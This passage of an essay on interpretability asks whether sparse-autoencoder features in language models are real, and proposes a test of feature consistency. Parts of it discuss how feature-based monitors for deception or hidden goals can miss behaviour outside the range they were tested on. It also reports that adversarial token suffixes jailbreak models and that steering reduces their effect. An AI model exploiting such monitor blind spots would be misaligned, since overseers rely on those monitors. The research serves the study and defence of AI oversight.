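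The definition of faithfulness doesn't single out one list either. The property and object dictionaries for the red and blue cubes and eggs both reproduce the layer's activations exactly, so both are faithful at that layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that explanations depend on the interpreter's theories and purposes. Training an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear, and a safety guarantee requires a more precise explanation than rough control does. A realist can accept this, because interpreters can choose which features to describe without creating them.

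### The pattern view

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. The pattern may have exceptions, as long as the description is still shorter when it includes them. Two people can therefore find different patterns in the same data and both be right.

Suppose an SAE entry is active on half of 1,000 texts. Recording its activity text by text takes 1,000 bits. If the label "about coffee" correctly predicts the activity for 95% of the texts, someone who has the texts needs only the label and about 286 bits to identify the exceptions. If the label "contains the letters *coff*" is right for 90%, the exceptions take about 469 bits. Both labels describe real patterns, although the first is better, while a label that is right for only half the texts saves no bits.

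Physicists also treat some patterns as things. A hole in a semiconductor is a place where an electron is missing, but treating holes as positively charged particles makes the material's behaviour much easier to predict. Few people would call this a mistake, even though a description that mentions only electrons is also correct.

Compression alone is too weak a standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. The pattern view also requires a pattern to predict new cases, which rules out a label that merely lists the texts on which the entry was active. If the label "about coffee" predicts the entry's activity in recipes but not in novels, the pattern is real only for recipes.

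### The pragmatic view

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends judging a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than searching for the one true division. The best division for controlling outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. Biologists likewise study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real one. They can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and, in another, explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels.

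A realist can accept that cells and organs are both real, so this comparison doesn't refute realism. Rival descriptions at the same level, such as properties and objects in the example of cubes and eggs, are harder cases for realism.

The best argument for pragmatism is that many tasks don't require knowing whether features are parts of the network or useful summaries of it. Regulators approve drugs based on trials without knowing every molecular effect, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* proposes a similar standard for steering. But a trial provides evidence about patients like those who took part. A researcher who wants a monitor to work on unfamiliar inputs needs some reason to expect its past success to continue, and a stable feature would provide one.

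### Smith's argument against the strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that much work on SAEs relied on an unstated form of realism, which he called the strong feature hypothesis. It implies that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model's computation, and that people could understand what each feature means. One proposed safety strategy depends on this hypothesis, since it involves listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous.

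Smith separated the hypothesis from weaker claims that often accompany it.

| Claim | Smith's assessment |
|---|---|
| Networks represent some things as directions | Well supported |
| Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions | Much less contentious than the strong claims |
| Everything a network represents is a direction | Probably false |
| Each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation | Probably false |

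The last two claims are independent. A network could compute entirely with directions that nobody can interpret, or it could represent understandable concepts in a format more complicated than directions.

Smith had several reasons for doubting that every direction has a single meaning. What counts as a simple concept is unclear, since "dog" can be one concept or a combination of many breeds. Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate such a variable in a language model would struggle to interpret it. A feature's meaning may also depend on how the model uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one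 grammatical task, but seemed to have a narrower role on the texts where they were most active.

His argument against the third claim also comes from Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. Suppose a chess program prefers one move to another because a search through thousands of positions gave that move a higher expected value. The program stores its decision somewhere but may not store a reason for it, because the preference is a product of the whole search. If a language model pursued a goal in this tacit way, a complete list of its explicit features might not include the goal.

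Some readers asked how anyone could test the hypothesis. One suggested that existing methods can't distinguish a network whose features are not directions from one whose features are directions that people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that didn't fit the linear model, such as the circle of weekdays, would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. He added that defenders could save the hypothesis by making the definition of a feature vaguer. Another reader argued for directions on theoretical grounds, saying that a network making a yes/no decision needs a boundary, and that a flat boundary has a direction perpendicular to it. Smith considered this an empirical question and thought the many successful examples were better evidence.

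He also pointed out that if the strong hypothesis is right, there is a true set of features that a large enough, well-tuned SAE should find. He said he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Song and colleagues later showed on artificial data that an SAE with the right settings can find a true set where one exists, but their experiments don't show that a language model has one.

In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have said more confidently that the hypothesis was wrong. He now thinks the claim about single meanings was probably always untenable because it leads to an infinite regress. If a model understands coffee by activating a coffee feature, something must explain how the feature understands coffee. He considers it more defensible to claim only that directions are a network's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, but he remains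 sceptical of this weaker claim too. He sees SAEs as useful for exploration and debugging, not as a way to find a model's true variables.

The regress is less damaging than Smith suggests. A realist only has to say that later layers use a feature in ways that make sense if it represents coffee, not that the feature understands anything. The regress shows that finding a feature doesn't fully explain understanding, but it doesn't rule out that the feature exists. Tacit representation is the more serious problem for a safety strategy based on listing features, because the strategy could fail even if every listed feature were real.

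### Does successful steering show that a feature is real?

In 1983 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the best reason to believe in electrons is that physicists can use them as tools. For example, they can spray electrons onto a metal ball to change its charge while studying something else. A similar argument would say that the coffee feature is real if adding a vector reliably makes a model write about coffee. Anthropic's researchers have used steering in roughly this way, turning features up and down to check their labels.

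In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested two of Anthropic's claims, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer models. They had no access to the inside of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of 32 SAEs, one for each layer, with 32,768 entries each. A language model had labelled the entries. The researchers compared these labels with the texts that activated the entries, then steered Llama by adding multiples of an entry's vector.

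The basic results held up. An entry in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly to closely related sentences than to loosely related ones. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita" when it wasn't steered, but wrote about coffee with a steering coefficient of 2. More abstract features, such as sadness and hypothetical statements, also worked. Steering was most effective in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

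Other entries did not behave as their labels suggested.

| Label | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also active on "exposure" in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on "coffee" alone |
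| Climate change and its impacts | Active on 96.67% of tokens |
| Tennis and related terms | Changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis at 2 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin |

When entries had similar labels, the labels were also poor guides to how the entries differed. Layer 18 had five entries about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to match each label. If the labels captured the differences, each entry should have responded more strongly to its own list than the other four entries did. This was true for only two of the five lists.

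These examples don't show how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues chose them by hand from one fairly small model and one family of SAEs, and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also fixed the random seed, so the switch from baseball to soccer may be an accident of one generated text. They conclude that a few easily found failures are cause for concern, which is reasonable for safety-critical uses, where an operator needs to know that a particular feature will work, but isn't evidence that most features are unreliable.

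Many of the failures are also labelling failures. The "coff" entry responds to certain letters, and suppressing it removes a word containing those letters. Its behaviour is predictable under the right label, so by Hacking's standard it may be a real part of the network, though not a coffee feature. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that an odd result could come from a bad label, a mixture of concepts or failed steering.

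Researchers need a stricter test of what a feature represents than whether it changes the model's topic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt one with three conditions. The activations must contain information about a property, the model must use that information, and inserting it into the activations for an input without the property must make the model treat that input as if it had the property. A coffee feature would meet the last condition if activating it made the model answer questions about a tea shop as though the shop sold coffee, but not if it only made the model mention coffee.

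Even this test can't show that a set of features is unique. In the example of cubes and eggs, adding the "red cube" direction with strength 1.41 changes the activation by (1, 1), and so does adding "red" and "cube" with strength 1 each. If the network then treats the picture as a red cube, the result confirms both descriptions. Hacking's argument therefore gives some support to realism about what steering changes, but much less to realism about one particular list of features. That support is also limited to contexts where steering works, and steering often fails when the context changes.

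### Do models converge on the same features?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If separately trained models learned the same features, those features would be less likely to be accidents of one training run.

Later evidence supports convergence in overall geometry. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) compared many models at once.

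1. Collect each model's activations for the same inputs.
2. Rotate each model's activations to match the average across models as closely as possible.
3. Recalculate the average and repeat until it stops changing.
4. Apply the final rotations to new inputs and measure how similar the models' activations are for each one.

They tested 12 language models on 300 new inputs, taking one model's activation for an input and finding the nearest activation in another model. The nearest activation came from the same input between 55% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.33% by chance. However, the average correlation along individual dimensions was only about 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 means that one model's values account for a quarter of the variance in another's, so a good deal of the models' geometry differed.

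Vision models agreed most on clear, typical images and least on cluttered or ambiguous ones. Much the same images caused disagreement within quite different groups of models. A feature could therefore match across models for typical inputs but not for unusual ones, where a monitor may matter most.

Saha and colleagues treat representations as equivalent if a rotation turns one into the other, so their study doesn't show that models share a list of features. Even a perfect match would not show whether either network's features were, for example, properties or objects. Hu and colleagues' predictions from one language model to another also concern relations between concepts, which don't determine a unique set of directions.

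Models can also converge on similar features for reasons other than the world having a unique set of them. Language models learn from overlapping human writing, and most use similar architectures and training methods. Photographs and text record what people found worth recording, at a scale people can perceive. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments and chose where to point them. A model trained only on simulations of quantum particles might have no feature for "dog" or "chair".

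Saha and colleagues' controls address part of this objection. Agreement scores from untrained vision models were largely unrelated to those from trained ones, so architecture alone doesn't explain which images produce agreement. For language models, the relationship was weakly positive. These controls don't separate the structure of the world from that of shared training data. To do that, researchers would have to compare models trained on data from very different sources.

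Why models converge matters less to the claim that features are parts of the network than to claims about reality. If human writing leads every model to develop the same "in French" feature, the feature is still a part of each model. But shared data could also produce a similar overall geometry in models that have no definite features, so researchers need to compare the features themselves.

### Which results would favour which position?

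A consistency test could help decide between realism and the pattern view, though some results would support realism about one part of a network and the pattern view about another.

| Result | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| The same features reappear across searches, regions and reasonable formal descriptions, and interventions have the predicted effects | Realism about those features |
| Several different lists predict new activations and interventions equally well | The pattern view |
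| Searches agree on a plane or curve but divide it into different directions | Realism about the plane or curve, and the pattern view about the directions |
| Features predict well within regions, but no common rule connects the regions | The pattern view, or realism about local features only |
| No list predicts well on new inputs, but some help with particular tasks | The pragmatic view |
| Features agree just as well in a network with random weights | None, since the method probably creates the agreement |

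The first result would make realism the better explanation, since the pattern view gives no reason to expect every search to find the same set of features. It would not refute the pattern view, because a unique set of features would also be a good pattern. Pragmatists could accept any of these results. For them, the test would show only how far they can trust a useful feature on untested inputs.

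The answer may also differ from feature to feature. Among the SAE entries that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, stable ones, such as "no longer", could be parts of the network even if unstable ones, such as words that begin with "Tor", are not.

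## What would a feature-consistency test need to show?

To decide between realism, the pattern view and pragmatism, researchers need a test that a feature can fail. Most experiments so far have varied one thing at a time, such as the context, the random seed or the formal description. The test below combines these existing methods and is not an established protocol. It applies to claims such as "one direction at layer 20 represents 'in French' in recipes, legal texts and chats, and the model uses it in all three".

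### Eight steps

| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the concept, the formal description and the pass mark in advance | "The feature exists", when the researcher changed the definition until something passed |
| 2. Choose regions without using the feature | "The label fits everywhere", when the researcher looked only where the feature was most active |
| 3. Fit the feature on separate data in each region, at least twice | "The concept has moved", when the fits are only noisy, or "the regions agree", when they share texts |
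| 4. Compare the fits on overlaps, around loops and in held-out regions | "One feature covers the whole range", when only neighbours agree |
| 5. Intervene in every region | "The model uses the feature", when the activations only contain the information |
| 6. Test rival concepts that tend to occur with the named one | "The feature stands for French", when it stands for formality |
| 7. Repeat under declared changes of formal description | "The feature is part of the network", when it depends on the coordinates or dictionary size |
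| 8. Repeat on arbitrary directions and on a network with random weights | "The model learned this feature", when the method finds such features anywhere |

A single word is rarely enough to define a concept. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) define each concept by pairing it with an opposite. They point out that a vector for "calm" measured against the average of many other emotions mostly captures the difference between positive and negative feelings, because most of the other emotions are negative. The vector captures something more specific when "calm" is measured against "anxious".

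The researcher also has to choose a layer, token position, type of probe and pass mark in advance. Suppose there is no feature to find, and each combination of these choices has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A researcher who tries 20 independent combinations has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. In an experiment with coding agents, Scherbakov and colleagues chose the layers and token positions that showed the clearest pattern, so they call the resulting curves descriptive.

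A researcher can define regions by the source of a text, such as cookbooks or contracts, or by clusters of activations. Defining them by how active the feature itself is makes the test circular. For example, the texts where a "French" feature is most active may all be French even if the feature is also weakly active on thousands of English texts. The researcher should also try several region sizes, because fits in neighbouring regions nearly always agree when the regions are small enough.

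Comparing the fits on overlaps and around loops can reveal a gradual drift or a reversed sign. Testing on a held-out region shows whether a single rule fitted on all the other regions also works there. The strength of this evidence depends on how many regions are held out. If a feature passes in 20 out of 20 randomly chosen regions, the researcher can be 95% confident only that it fails in less than about 14% of the intended range. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 regions without a failure.

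### How much agreement is enough?

The cosine between two random directions in a space with n dimensions has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. If the "in French" directions from two regions have a cosine of 0.10, their agreement is more than six standard deviations above chance, so they are almost certainly related. But only 1% of either direction's squared length lies along the other (the square of the cosine), so neither could replace the other. A consistency test should therefore require at least above-chance agreement, with a threshold that depends on what the feature will be used for.

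Chance agreement is higher when the researcher picks the best of many matches. Among 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.07 with it. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore compares each stability score with the score that random dictionaries get on the same metric. It also treats comparisons between seeds as dependent, because different pairs can share a training run. Five runs give ten pairs, and each run appears in four of them.

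Random directions can also be too easy a baseline. In Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the vector for "warmth versus coldness" has a median cosine of 0.163 with the 1,035 other concept vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues fitted. This is ten standard deviations above chance, although many of those concepts have little to do with warmth. The vectors overlap because they share a few directions, the largest of which roughly separates good from bad. Six directions account for 64% of the vectors' total squared length. Better baselines are directions fitted in the same way to unrelated concepts, or to the same texts with shuffled labels.

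Noise has the opposite effect, since it makes two fits of the same feature disagree. Suppose a researcher fits "in French" twice on different recipes and gets a cosine of 0.80 between the fits. Two fits on legal texts also agree at 0.80, and a recipe fit and a legal fit agree at 0.70. The corrected agreement between the regions is

corrected cosine = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A′) × c(B, B′))

where A and A′ are the two fits in one region, and B and B′ are the two in the other. Here it is 0.70 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.875.

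The correction assumes that each fit is its region's true direction plus a random error perpendicular to everything else, which is nearly true in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each fit then has a cosine of √0.80 with its region's true direction, so the cosine between a recipe fit and a legal fit is 0.80 times the cosine between the two true directions. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 gives a cosine of 0.875 between the true directions, which puts them about 29 degrees apart. The uncorrected cosine of 0.70 would put them about 46 degrees apart.

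The refits must use as much data as the fits they correct. If each refit uses only half of a region's texts and the agreement between the two halves' refits is 0.80, the agreement between fits on all the texts would be 2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80) = 0.89. Using 0.89 instead of 0.80 lowers the corrected cosine from 0.875 to 0.79.

The correction is unreliable when the fits are very noisy. If the refits agree at only 0.30, a cross-region cosine of 0.28 becomes 0.93, and one of 0.33 becomes 1.1, which is impossible for a cosine. The researcher should therefore set a minimum for agreement within a region and collect more data if agreement falls below it. The correction also doesn't remove bias. If all the French recipes come from one website, the refits may agree perfectly on a direction that partly represents the website's style.

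### A study of 1,036 concept vectors

Scherbakov and colleagues had enough data to separate noise from real differences. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as "admitting error" and "hiding error", and had two language models write matched stories that share a setup and characters but express opposite sides of a pair. The stories covered five languages and ten genres, with 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, or about two million in total, for roughly $500. Each pair's concept vector is the average activation for one side minus the average for the other.

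A classification score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 means the two sides are perfectly separated. Good classification took far fewer stories than finding a stable direction.

| Stories per side | Classification of new stories | Cosine between independent fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | – | 0.994–0.995 |

By the reasoning above, a vector fitted on eight stories has a cosine of only about 0.62 to 0.69 with the direction that unlimited stories would give. The cosine between two such vectors, fitted in different regions, could therefore be 0.4 even if the concept's direction were the same in both.

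With 500 stories per side, noise is small enough for a test to detect real changes in direction. When Scherbakov and colleagues fitted vectors on one language model's stories and tested them on the other's, classification scores stayed between 0.993 and 0.998. But the vectors from the two sets of stories had a typical cosine of about 0.87. If refits on one model's stories agree as well as refits on the mixed stories do, correcting for noise raises the cosine only to about 0.875, so the direction depends on which model wrote the stories. Classification scores barely drop because a 29-degree difference in direction preserves most of the separation between the two sides.

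Holding out a language or a genre also left classification almost perfect, with cosines of about 0.95 and 0.92. These vectors would therefore pass a test that compares how well they classify stories from different sources, but fail one that required a cosine of at least 0.95 in every case.

Changing how the story appears in the prompt also turned the vectors, but in a more orderly way. Average cosine similarities between formats ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. Vectors for emotional and moral concepts barely moved, while those for verbosity and ways of reasoning moved most. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the movement across all the concepts. Because the vectors moved partly together, one rule might convert vectors from one format to another.

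The study also used a four-step test to check whether similar concepts have distinct vectors. The closest neighbour of "warmth versus coldness" is "empathy versus indifference", with a cosine similarity of 0.943.

1. Split each concept's stories into two halves of 500 per side, and fit a vector on each.
2. Use the agreement between the halves to estimate the noise in a vector fitted on all the stories.
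3. Measure the cosine between each concept and its nearest neighbour across halves, so that shared noise can't make them look more alike.
4. Convert both results to sines, which measure how far apart two directions are, and divide the separation by the noise.

With a typical half-sample agreement of 0.994, the full set's agreement is about 0.997 and the noise is about 0.08. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.943 is at a distance of 0.33, roughly four times the noise. The ratio of distance to noise exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models tested.

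So the vectors for warmth and empathy differ by more than estimation noise. But a monitor still can't easily distinguish the two concepts, because moving an activation by 1 along "empathy" raises its "warmth" reading by 0.943. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

The researchers also tested the vectors on real conversations and web pages. For each side of each concept, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from a sample of 128,000 and asked a language model whether the marked passages expressed the concept. About half of the texts (49–54%) had at least one passage that clearly did. Some concepts may have had fewer than 128 genuine examples in the sample, so this percentage is not a fair measure of the vectors' precision. The result does show that near-perfect scores on invented stories don't carry over directly to searches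 of ordinary text.

### Does the intervention have the same effect everywhere?

If a direction stands for "in French" everywhere, adding it to the model's activations on an English recipe, contract or chat should make the model continue each in French. The researcher should scale the added vector to the usual length of activations in each region and compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

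Random pushes can have a large effect by themselves. Scherbakov and colleagues studied attacks that add a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful request to make the model comply. They steered the model against the attack along five safety-related directions and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Attack without steering | Random directions | Safety directions |
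|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.091 |

In Qwen, random directions produced a third of the reduction that the safety directions did, so comparing only the first and last columns would overstate the role of safety features. In Llama, random directions had almost no effect. The Gemma results are not very informative because the attack rarely succeeded in the first place.

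A broken output can also score highly. When Scherbakov and colleagues pushed Qwen much harder towards 20 concepts in seven languages, the only concept it expressed at the two highest strengths was "uses first-person", and it did so by repeating the word "I". The test should therefore also measure whether the output is fluent and still responds to the prompt.

### "Blue" or "RGB triple"?

Researchers often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a case from May in which this method goes wrong. The question "What is the color of a sapphire?" activated three features that all seemed related to blue, but only one of them changed the model's answer from "blue" to "red" when inhibited.

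Anthropic's researchers concluded that one of the ineffective features represents the RGB triple, the red, green and blue values that make up a colour code. The feature promotes the word "blue", and the texts that activate it look blue-related at first glance. But it connects to later features for all three values, and given those connections, the texts make more sense as examples of red, green and blue as a group.

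A few well-chosen texts could test this interpretation.

| Text | If the feature stands for "blue" | If it stands for "RGB triple" |
|---|---|---|
| Code listing red, green and blue values | Active | Active |
| A description of a clear blue sky | Active | Inactive |
| Code that sets a colour to pure red | Inactive | Active |

The first kind of text can't distinguish the two labels, however many examples the researcher reads.

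Intervening in only one context can also make it look as if a feature has no causal effect when it does. Two features for green were active for "What is the color of grass?", but only one of them changed the answer when inhibited. The other connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, in which green is 00FF00. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer to 0000FF, which is blue.

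To see whether connections to later features help more generally, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they inhibited it. They asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to have this effect. The score is 0 if the right feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so random ranking averages 0.5.

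| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most strongly activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The activating texts were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers deliberately chose features that looked alike. Later features helped modestly, but the sample was only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary. These results are a good reason to test labels by intervention, but they don't show how often ordinary labels are wrong.

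### Ruling out rival concepts

It is hard to tell whether a probe detects the named concept or a rival concept that usually occurs with it. Suppose half the texts in a test are French and half are English, and 90% of the French texts but only 10% of the English ones are formal. A probe that detects only formality would identify French with 90% accuracy. Its accuracy would fall to 50% if the test had equal numbers of formal French, informal French, formal English and informal English texts. The opposite-day questions separated facts from expected answers in the same way.

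For almost any concept, a concept vector could classify stories very well just by detecting words. The word "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 English stories that illustrated "admitting error" and in none of the contrasting stories. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs, with no access to a language model's activations, separated the two sides of a typical concept with a score of 0.986.

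Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether the vectors for ten concepts depend on a few telltale words. They replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns such as "thing" and refitted the vectors. Eight of the new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the lowest, for "utilitarian push", was 0.78. Replacing 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or higher. So most of these vectors don't depend on a few such words, but they could still depend on many weaker ones, because the word classifier uses the whole vocabulary. A stricter test would keep replacing words until that classifier did no better than chance, and then refit the vectors.

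### Can a test distinguish features from arbitrary directions?

A feature could pass all these checks and still reflect the texts used to find it more than the model. Heimersheim raises this worry in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* In one example, a model is trained without Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on the model's activations for Wikipedia articles. The SAE might learn a direction for Wikipedia's citation style because that direction helps to compress the activations. Heimersheim would not count it as a feature of the model, because nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for that style.

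As another example, an SAE trained on activations from strategy games might learn a direction for "strategic deception" because the deceptive moves in those games happen to form a cluster. If the model produces deception through a broader feature for power dynamics, a monitor based on the SAE's direction would miss deception outside the games.

Heimersheim proposes giving someone five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and asking which are real. The person may examine the model's weights and use an individual prompt, but not the dataset. There are 252 ways to choose five items from ten, so someone guessing would have a 0.4% chance of a perfect score. The hard part is making the fakes similar enough. If they differed in length or in how often they were active, the person could identify them without learning anything about how the model works.

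Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's later experiments on error correction were a step towards such a test, but some directions that passed did not otherwise behave like features.

Researchers have also tried to identify features by how much they depend on the weights. Their measure adapts the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely a network's weights must be set to preserve its behaviour. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings that keep the error below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the error is w₁² and a second weight, w₂, has no effect, the volume is proportional to √ε, so λ is 0.5. If both weights matter and the error is w₁² + w₂², the volume is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. The feature-targeted version uses the error in one direction's readings instead of the error in the whole model's output.

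In an exploratory experiment on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the average coefficient was 60.7 for 500 SAE features and 21.9 for 500 random directions. A single cut-off on the coefficient misclassified about four of the 1,000. A simpler measure misclassified about ten. It was the change in the model's predictions when a direction's value was replaced with its average on the 16 inputs where the direction was most active.

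These results show that SAE features differ from random directions, but random directions are easy to distinguish because they ignore how the activations are distributed. Mixtures of several SAE features, or differences between two activations, would be harder to distinguish from single features. A mixture might even get a higher coefficient than a single feature, because its reading depends on the weights behind all the features in it.

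### Features in networks that learned nothing

Another control applies the same method to a different model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each SAE feature, and the researchers measured how well a language model could use the explanation to tell which marked words had activated the feature.

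In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The gap was larger in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Scores fell to about chance only when each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

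A random network can preserve structure that is already in the text. If it gives the word "coffee" a similar activation each time, an SAE can learn a "coffee" feature that is easy to explain, although the network has learned nothing about coffee. Heap and colleagues found signs of this by measuring entropy, or how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature active on only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

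Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores may fail to reveal a difference between what SAEs find in trained models and in random ones. SAEs may still find more in trained models. Later work suggests that other measures do better at revealing the difference. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a random copy of GPT-2 than in the trained model.

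*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Its most successful baseline scored close to ordinary SAEs but was only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to learn. With fully fixed random directions, the SAEs explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE of the same type. In another type of SAE, fixing the directions lowered scores for editing facts from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Both measures therefore detect some learning. But fixed random directions matched full training at one setting (0.70) when the task was to identify a concept from a single SAE entry. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck.

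A consistency test should put a random copy of the model through every step, including the search for the best match. If "in French" features agree across regions as well in the random copy as in the trained model, their agreement may come only from French words having consistent vectors.

### What each outcome would establish

| Outcome | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
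| Neighbouring regions agree, but no single rule fits them all | Several local features, each usable in its own region | Whether a curved or higher-dimensional feature connects them |
| One rule fits every region, but interventions have no consistent effect | The activations contain the concept throughout the range, and one probe can read it | Whether the model uses the concept, perhaps along another direction |
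| The feature passes under only one formal description | A feature relative to that description, which may still be useful | Whether the network contains anything that corresponds to it |
| The feature passes every step | One feature stands for the concept throughout the tested range, and the model uses it there | Untested regions and descriptions, and whether a different set of features would do equally well |

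If interventions fail, the probe can still serve as a monitor, but changing the model's behaviour will require a different direction. If only one description works, anyone who uses the feature has to use the same coordinates, dictionary and probe type that the researcher tested.

### Would a strict test reject useful features?

Few features would pass all eight steps, and some that failed would still be useful. The steering vectors in Braun's thesis changed behaviour as intended on average, although they shifted it in the wrong direction on about a third of the prompts. That may be enough for a modest goal, such as making a chatbot slightly more polite.

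A strict rule can also reject sound features by chance. If a feature has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent comparisons, its chance of passing all 20 is only 36%. The researcher can allow for this by deciding in advance how many failures to accept, or by estimating the size of each disagreement instead of only recording pass or fail.

A test needs to cover only the uses and contexts that the claim covers. Anthropic's feature for the hex code of green fails as a general feature for "green", since changing it has no effect on the model's answer about grass. As a feature for writing green in hex, it passes the one intervention that the researchers reported, and further tests could stay within questions about colour codes. A claim about an "in French" feature could likewise be limited to reading the concept in recipes and legal texts, without covering steering.

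The amount of evidence needed can also depend on the kind of claim. Heimersheim notes that if SAE features are just useful tools for describing and steering activations, there is no reason to expect a special connection to how the model works. Someone who takes that view could skip the comparison with arbitrary directions, but it is needed to support the claim that the model itself understands the world through these features.

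Limiting a claim helps only if users can recognise inputs outside its range. For a monitor of recipes and legal texts, checking the document type may be enough. Recognising such inputs is harder for a monitor that must detect deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for inputs unlike any in the test.
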